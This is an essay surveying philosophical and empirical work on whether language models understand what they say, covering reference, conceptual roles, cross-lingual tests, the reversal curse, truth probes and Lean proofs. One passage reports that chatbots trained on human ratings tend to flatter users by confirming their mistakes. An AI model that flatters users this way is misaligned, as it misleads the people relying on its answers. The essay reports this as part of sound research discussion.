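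Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that a language model is a member of our linguistic community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a word takes an intention to borrow it. Kripke, whose account of names lies behind the argument about Luke, said the same. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some unspoken intention to borrow may be necessary, and leave open whether models have one. But they warn against asking more of models than we ask of small children, who use names successfully without any clear idea of a linguistic community.

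They end with Izzy, who lives from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages from his brainwaves. He eventually writes things like "Get me out of here!" and sentences about Peano. Most people would probably say that his words refer, although he has never seen anything but text. The case is less helpful than it looks, because people may be crediting Izzy with intentions on the grounds that he is a human being who wants to get out.

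Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that nothing inside a language model seems to depend on what the words mean. If people had used the same English sentences in the same patterns but with very different meanings, a model trained on their text would have ended up with the same weights and given the same answers.

A supporter of Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Before anyone on that planet or on Earth knew any chemistry, people on both could have had exactly the same beliefs about what they called "water" and still have referred to different liquids. Two identical models could likewise refer to different things. It is also hard to imagine everything people have written staying the same but being about something else, since what they write depends so much on how things are. Still, if the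 model's numbers would be the same either way, they can't be what makes its words refer to one thing and not another, and the model can't point to a river, as people on Putnam's two planets could.

### Roles, ratings and pictures

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to Bender and Koller in 2022 that much of meaning isn't reference. On their view, the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice or a prime number, and people learn what these are mostly by learning how they relate to other things. A model could learn such relations from text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that these relations are similarly important for reference, and that if a model's words can refer at all, it will be because of them.

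The theory is most plausible for words such as "and". A person who means "and" by a word will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer each from "A and B". Models mostly get these inferences right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can have the same structure without meaning "and", for example if a lamp comes on only when two switches are both on. The pattern amounts to "and" only when A and B are claims that can be true or false. This is right about the lamp, but it counts against models only if their sentences aren't such claims, which the rest of the paper was supposed to prove. Piantadosi and Hill would say that the sentences on either side of "and" get their meaning from their own connections.

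Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree that the patterns in text reflect the world to some extent, since people tend, for instance, to describe events in the order they happened. But they don't think a match between a model's vectors and the world is enough for the vectors to represent anything, because one can find some match between almost any two collections of things. They think a state must also have a causal connection to the thing it represents, and a job at which it can fail. The connection may run through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, and our thoughts are about uranium because of what others have told us. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model is one more link in such a chain.

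A job that concerns the world is harder to find. Predicting the next token is a task about text, and a model can do it perfectly while repeating a popular falsehood. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on people's ratings adds a different task. Raters have instructions to prefer truthful answers, so a model that says something false fails at something it was trained to do, and whether it fails depends on facts about the world.

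They conclude that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to mean anything. A program that learns to match photographs with captions connects words with images, but it has no task that it would fail by being wrong about the world. They also imagine recordings of everything that people see, hear, feel and do over a lifetime. A model trained to predict what comes next in these recordings would know far more about the structure of the world than one trained on text, but it would still have only records of other people's contact with things.

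The argument from ratings depends on what the ratings reward. Stone and Stojnić point out that raters often prefer an answer that supports their own mistake to one that corrects it, and chatbots trained on such ratings tend to flatter their users. The training may therefore have given the model the function of pleasing people, and telling the truth is only one way to do that. Schüle doubts that such training changes much inside the model, because earlier models without it handled meanings about as well. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not arguing that models understand anything.

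### Full minds, or none needed

Cappelen and Dever argue that systems like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from what people observe. ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and they say the natural explanation is that it understands the questions and has beliefs about the answers. They think philosophers should not start from the details of the computation and conclude that the system is "just" a predictor of tokens. When critics list things that models lack, such as a body or contact with the objects they talk about, Cappelen and Dever reply that models do not lack them, or that some people lack them too and still think. They deliberately leave consciousness out of the argument.

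Cappelen and Dever's view would settle the question about Jonny, because a system with beliefs about Edinburgh would understand sentences about it. But Searle's room was designed to show that something can give good answers without understanding them, so the case for their view can't rest on good answers alone. Stone and Stojnić also complain that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what an intention to communicate would be in a system like ChatGPT, although engineers know a lot about how it works.

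Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein find the meaning of a model's words in what people do with them. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a chatbot's sentence becomes advice or a mistake only when people treat it as such, and that people do all the checking and bear all the responsibility. So ChatGPT can't owe Guinzburg an apology, even if it generates one. Fenoglio thinks a better model wouldn't change this, because the system would still lack a position among people who can challenge one another, demand reasons and withdraw their trust. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

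Fenoglio describes responsibility well but is less convincing about understanding. Jonny is in the position Fenoglio describes. He can assure another reader that the line of Chinese is true, that reader can hold him to it, and he will look foolish if Chen was joking, but he still doesn't understand the line. A four-year-old understands "Your dinner is ready", though nobody holds a four-year-old responsible for much.

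*Technohybridism* (2026) surveys related positions, including the view that human readers add the meaning to a model's outputs. It also raises the question of what happens when these outputs go back into ordinary use. If people learn a word mainly from models, and models learn it from text that other models wrote, people and models may end up relying on each other for its meaning. But somebody has to be able to recognise what the word refers to, as some people can recognise elms.

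### What would close the gap

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that "Edinburgh" in a model's output refers to Edinburgh, then the characters that Jonny copies out for his friend in Beijing refer to things too. He even meets the demand for an intention, since he intends them to mean whatever they mean in the book. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a similar case. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, doesn't know which kind of bat is meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window". Her word "bat" means whatever the first speaker's did, but she may not know what she has reported.

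So a model whose words refer could still be in Jonny's position, or in Putnam's with elms and beeches. Models can do more with a sentence than Jonny can with his line of Chinese, because they can say what follows from it and what conflicts with it. Mandelkern and Linzen remark that connections between words are what a language model works with. But the man who has memorised Searle's rulebook can make these inferences too, as long as he works only in Chinese.

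Those who think that models understand therefore need to show that a model can use what it learns from one sentence in other tasks. If it learns from a Chinese text that Edinburgh is the capital, this should change its answer to the English question about Glasgow, and also how it labels a map or books a train. This should happen even when the training text contains no ready-made answer, because otherwise a large store of associations might be enough to produce the right responses.

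Each theory also has something of its own to supply:

- Supporters of conceptual roles have to say which connections are enough, which is difficult even for people.
- If ratings are supposed to tie a model's words to the world, there should be evidence that the model keeps to the truth when the raters would prefer something else.
- Cappelen and Dever need to say what would be different about a model that produced the same answers without any beliefs.

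The sceptics Hattiangadi and Schoubye would also have to explain why the states that separate the two kinds of bat inside a model are not concepts, by a standard that people's unconscious concepts would meet. Their claim about intentions, even if correct, is about producing sentences, and someone who reads a newspaper silently understands it without intending to communicate anything. To show that a model is like Jonny, they have to rely on their other claim, that it has no beliefs, even unconscious ones, about what words mean. Whether that is true depends on what happens inside the network.

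## Tests that separate understanding from knowing which sentences are true

If someone asked Jonny again whether the line of Chinese was true, he would answer correctly, and nobody would notice that he couldn't read it. The quiz question about Glasgow reveals this because it is about the same fact in another language. Maria, who had forgotten what "contraposed" meant, also picked the right option on her exam and went wrong only when someone asked about a consequence. So having a language model sort true sentences from false ones isn't enough to test whether it is in their position. Researchers can also ask it for the same fact in another language or in the reverse direction, ask what follows from the fact, and ask for examples of the concepts involved.

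People make slips about things they understand, so a wrong answer alone doesn't prove a lack of understanding. A mistake like Jonny's, which he couldn't have avoided by thinking harder, is stronger evidence.

### The same fact in another language

An experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) is similar to Jonny's quiz. The researchers took a model trained on English text and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed every mention of the people and things in the test facts. The model could therefore get these facts right in Persian only by drawing on what it had learned in English. It did so for a small fraction of them, mostly general facts. Facts related to Persian carried over much less often.

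*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares 30 models' answers to the same trivia questions in six languages. The larger models were more accurate, but several with over 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, looked for ways to recover the missing facts from six models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. Some of their questions were about things that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested, and they asked these questions in the other languages. When they told a model to consider where the fact came from, choose a language to reason in and translate the answer back, it got 53% of these questions right, about 15 percentage points more than when it answered directly.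 Reasoning in the language of the question added only about 6 points.

Jonny could not have helped himself this way. The models could translate the question and the answer, and they had often learned the fact, but they didn't always recall it when asked in a different language. Similarly, a chemist who studied in German may remember the name of a compound only when she thinks in German, although she understands the question in English.

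Models answer inconsistently across languages partly because of names. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that they hardly ever give consistent answers if they fail to match the names of the things involved. Jonny has a similar problem, because he can't tell which characters stand for Edinburgh.

Researchers can also train models to be consistent. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) collected 60,000 facts in 12 languages and compared several training methods. The method that improved consistency most no longer helped when the models had to write their answers freely, so a model can learn to agree with itself on one kind of question without doing so on another.

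### The same fact from the other end

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed on questions that started from B. They called this the reversal curse. For example, a model might name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent's name.

A model that can recall a fact in one direction but not the other might not grasp that "is the parent of" and "is the child of" describe the same relation from opposite ends. Or it might grasp this but be unable to recall a fact in an order it has never seen, because it learned by predicting text from left to right. Controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) support the second explanation. The models had learned how opposite relations work, and when their training included both orders, they answered almost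 equally well in both directions.

*Agentic Large Language Models* adds that the reversal curse affects only facts that a model has stored in training. If the fact is in the prompt, models reverse it easily. People have a similar problem with vocabulary cards, which may teach them to translate French words into English but not English words into French. Jonny's problem is different, because he couldn't reverse the line of Chinese even with the book open.

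Reversing a statement also takes more than swapping its subject and object. "Ann is older than Ben" implies that Ben is younger than Ann, not that Ben is older than Ann. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a test that ignores this may reward models for reversing statements that shouldn't be reversed.

### What follows from a fact

Jonny can't draw any conclusions about Scotland from the line of Chinese. Researchers can test whether a model can draw conclusions from what it reads by giving it a claim whose consequences few people have written about. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models reason about a world where force equals mass times velocity. In the real world, force equals mass times acceleration, so a puck on frictionless ice keeps sliding after the player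 stops pushing it. In the imagined world, the puck would stop immediately, because without a force it would have no velocity. Textbooks are full of real-world answers, so a model that relied on familiar text would tend to give those.

In five attempts each, Claude Opus 4.7 passed three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Gemini 3.1 Pro once. Five attempts are too few to rank the models, all of which now have successors. But a model that could only repeat familiar text seems unlikely to pass even once.

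Another test adds a fact to a model by changing its parameters, then checks whether the model's answers about related facts change too. Roi Cohen and colleagues ran this test in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). If an edit makes Jack a certain man's son, the model's output should also identify Jack as the brother of that man's daughter. The editing methods they tested mostly changed the one fact but not its consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. The Persian experiment suggests that facts from training still didn't spread easily in 2026, at least in the kind of model it used.

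Models seem to do much more with a sentence they are reading than with one they read in training. A person who crams for an exam may also recite a fact without having thought about what it implies, but he can usually work out the implications when asked.

Models and people share some failures. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 46 open models on everyday problems in which changing one word changes the right answer. Both did well on a problem about soup on a stove, but often went wrong on a version where the soup gets colder. The people presumably understood the word "soup", so these errors alone don't show that a model doesn't understand it.

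### Using a concept

A person who understands a concept should apply it in the same way when she gives an example and when she judges one. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this on ten models and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule. A model might be asked to write a valid example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge whether the example was valid. GPT-5.2's two answers agreed about 93% of the time on this task. GPT-5.2 did little better than chance when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer the rewritten question.

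Consistency was a poor guide to correctness. Mancoridis and Hitzig also used a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, and found that the more consistent models were more likely to repeat them. This held only when comparing models, and a given model was no more likely to make mistakes with the concepts it applied most consistently. Still, a model can be consistent and wrong, like someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables and so writes every haiku incorrectly.

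The haiku example comes from the earlier paper that started this line of work, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In it, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who can define a haiku correctly can normally recognise and write one too. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to write an example and 40% of those that asked it to edit one.

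The paper gives a failure rate of 0.55 on yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example of a concept. The models got about 28% of these questions wrong, and the paper doubled the rate so that random guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the doubling and halves all the rates, but the paper doubled only this one. The post's complaint that nobody gave the same tasks to people is more convincing, since students often memorise definitions that they can't apply.

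In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly said that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

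Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think the comparison is unfair because GPT-4o did have relevant abilities. It could explain the scheme and spot the mistake, but these abilities didn't control what it wrote. In people, explaining, doing and checking usually go together, so an examiner who tests one can guess the others. Queloz and Beckmann argue that in models they may depend on separate mechanisms that compete with one another. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the right mechanism was missing, inactive or overridden by another.

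Among the models of 2025, GPT-4o rejected its own examples about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so about 2% of the time. Reasoning doesn't always help, though. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models judged definitions that the researchers had subtly falsified. One definition described spare parts that stay switched off "until a failure occurs", without saying that the failure has to be in a main part. All the models missed the problem in 69 of the false definitions, and both reasoning models accepted another 78 that at least one other model rejected. The paper suggests that the reasoning models knew enough to fill in the missing words without noticing that they were missing. People do something similar when they take "No brain trauma is too minor to ignore" as sensible advice.

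Failures of this kind can quickly become less common. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) reports results on puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, solved 14% of the puzzles about "above" and "below", and its slightly smaller successor Qwen3.5-27B solved 73%. On puzzles about "same" and "different", the successor still solved only 36%.

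### Probes for truth

The tests so far concern what a model writes. Researchers can also look inside a model for a sign that it treats a statement as true, usually with a probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) explain how to make one in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They feed a model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", each labelled true or false. One of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, processes text in 32 layers, and its state at each point in the text is a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. They record this list at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole statement.

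They then look for weights that separate the true statements from the false ones. If **h** is the list of numbers, after subtracting the average over all the training statements, and **w** is the list of weights, the probe's estimate of the chance that the statement is true is

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−**w**·**h**))

Here **w**·**h** means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. A computer adjusts the weights until the estimates fit the labels. Researchers call the resulting weights a truth direction, and test it on statements that weren't used to set the weights. A score of 1 means the probe always ranks true statements above false ones, 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and 0 means it always ranks true statements below false ones.

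By the fourth layer, probes for simple statements about cities scored almost 1. But the same probes scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10 when Poulis and colleagues applied them to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The early probes had apparently detected whether the city and the country belonged together, which gives the wrong answer when the statement contains "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. Probes had more trouble with statements that required counting or several steps of arithmetic, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities.

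A probe might also pick up on the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this for probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. The probes were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on claims about what Spanish words mean in English. They got 97% right, while a classifier that saw only the wording got 49%, so they had found something more general than wording. But a probe trained on "larger than" statements alone got only 7% of "smaller than" statements right in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% in one with 70 billion.

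Probes also work better on some new topics than on others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that they carry over well to simple logical variations of a statement, but less well to exam and trivia questions. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports scores of 0.84 for anatomy and 0.61 for abstract algebra, and argues that the signal depends on how closely a statement resembles text the model has seen.

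Even a signal that perfectly separates true statements from false ones may have no effect on what the model writes. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes separated every true negated statement from every false one in two models trained only to predict text. But one model's answers reflected the difference only weakly, and the other's tended to be the wrong way round. Both models answered well after further training on example answers. The probes were already perfect before this training, so it apparently improved the models' use of information they already had.

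*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) explains why a network that only predicts text would track truth. Its network is trained on rows of four arbitrary symbols, which stand for a subject, its attribute, a second subject and that subject's attribute. Each subject has one correct attribute, but in some rows the attributes are random. If the first attribute in a row is wrong, the second is likely to be wrong too, so a network that tracks whether the first is correct can predict the second better. People's writing is similar, since someone who has just made three false claims is likely to make another. A network trained on these rows develops the same kind of truth signal as large language models do.

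The symbols in those rows have no meaning, yet the network can track which pairs are correct. A truth probe therefore shows at most that a model tracks which statements are true. It gives one number for each statement, and the number may be the same for "Paris is in France" and "Copper conducts electricity". Chen gave Jonny this kind of information when he said the line was true. To find out whether a model also distinguishes the statements by their meaning, researchers have to look for something that varies with their content.

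### Signs of what the text describes

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small network described in *Agentic Large Language Models*. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained it to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but probes could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations to flip a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. So the network was using the positions, not just carrying information from which a probe could reconstruct them.

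Language models contain similar traces of the world. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark recovered the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the activations of Llama-2. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant woman's symptoms and asked what else a doctor should ask her about. The model suggested visual disturbances, a symptom of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication that the prompt didn't name. Parts of the network that respond to pre-eclampsia had become active before it answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a sign of gallbladder disease, its other main candidate diagnosis.

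Success on a task is not enough to show understanding. Queloz and Beckmann mention a model that very reliably sorted film reviews into good and bad, but relied partly on the actors' names. When researchers swapped in the name of an actor whose films usually got the opposite verdict, the model often changed its answer.

Failing a test doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the next turn of Manhattan taxis. Its turns were almost always legal, but the street map they reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets, and its performance collapsed when they forced detours. They concluded that the network was very far from having the true map. In 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague found an accurate map of Manhattan in the network's activations. The network had trouble keeping track of where the taxi was on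 that map, especially on unfamiliar routes, as a driver who knows the city might.

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry". This means parts of the network whose organisation reflects the relevant relations in the subject, which the case activates correctly, and which control the answer. On its long detours, the taxi network met only the first condition. The definition is useful to a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, but it describes something closer to understanding a subject than understanding a sentence. For example, a circuit can add numbers reliably even if nothing in the network connects those numbers with sheep.

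### Proof checkers

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its proof checker, a small program called the kernel, applies fixed rules to the form of the expressions to check whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. Because these rules are known, we don't need a probe to find out how the kernel works. It certifies theorems more reliably than any mathematician, but hardly anybody thinks it understands them. If it accepts a proof, the theorem is true, as long as the axioms are. A rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is false, because another proof may work.

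Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's article *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, and the company published it in September 2026.

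Someone who trusts Lean but can't read it learns from this that a certain line of code is a theorem, which puts her in Jonny's position. To know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, she also has to know that the line says what Fermat's Last Theorem says. The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches what mathematicians mean by the English one.

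A person can know that a sentence is true without understanding what it says. In Lean's usual arithmetic of whole numbers from 0 upwards, subtraction stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every such n. A reader who took the minus sign in its ordinary sense would think Lean had certified something absurd.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy case, because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A careful reader needs to check that a, b and c must all be positive, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. She should also check that some n can meet the conditions. If somebody had mistakenly required n to be both above 2 and below 3, the "theorem" would be easy to prove because it would apply to no equations. The proof uses much harder ideas, such as elliptic curves and modular forms, but she doesn't need to check their definitions. The statement doesn't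 mention them, so the theorem would still follow even if one of those definitions differed from the standard one.

The theorem that Ruth read about is harder to check because its statement refers to smooth four-dimensional spaces. If the formal definition of "smooth" were wrong, Lean could have certified a theorem about something else. Specialists guard against this by reading the definitions and by proving simple results that should follow from them, such as that the ordinary sphere counts as smooth. A bad definition will often fail such a test. But each test produces only another formal theorem, so somebody still has to recognise that the definition captures what topologists mean. That person needs to understand both Lean and topology, as Chen understands both Chinese and English.

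An AI system could also do this job, which would help because there is now far more formal mathematics than people can read. But the kernel can't check this work, so anyone who relies on the system needs some other reason to think it knows what "smooth" means in both languages.

### What passing the tests supports

In late 2026 the strongest models can translate between widely spoken languages, explain what a passage implies, and write proofs of deep theorems that Lean accepts. Their failures on the tests above are uneven, and often go away when the relevant fact is in the prompt or the model reasons before it answers. Jonny's failure would not go away under those conditions, because he had the line in front of him and could have thought about it all evening. So these models are not in his position with most of the sentences they handle, although they may come close to it with facts they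 learned in training in only one language and one wording.

If understanding a sentence means being able to use it, draw inferences from it and notice what conflicts with it, then these results are good evidence that models understand many sentences, though less reliably than their fluency suggests. If understanding also requires contact with the things described, or an intention to mean something, the results don't show that models have either.

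Searle could reply that the man in his room would pass all the tests. If the man worked through Othello-GPT's calculations by hand, the positions of the pieces would be in the numbers on his scratch paper, and altering the right numbers would change the moves he handed back, but he would have no idea he was playing a game. On this view, finding a board in the numbers shows only that the symbols have more structure than he knew about.

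The man in Searle's room doesn't understand, but the critics who say that the whole system understands never claimed that he did. The experiments make their view easier to defend, because they show that the process isn't just looking up which squiggle follows which. Something on the paper corresponds to the board and determines the moves. If something in a player's brain did the same, we would naturally call it her grasp of the position. Searle would have to say what else the brain has, and he never did.

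No test result could refute Searle, because he holds that running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program does. His argument applies equally to GPT-4o when it wrote "soft" to rhyme with "out" and to a model that gets the rhyme right, so it can't show which of a model's answers depend on what a sentence says and which depend only on having seen the sentence before.
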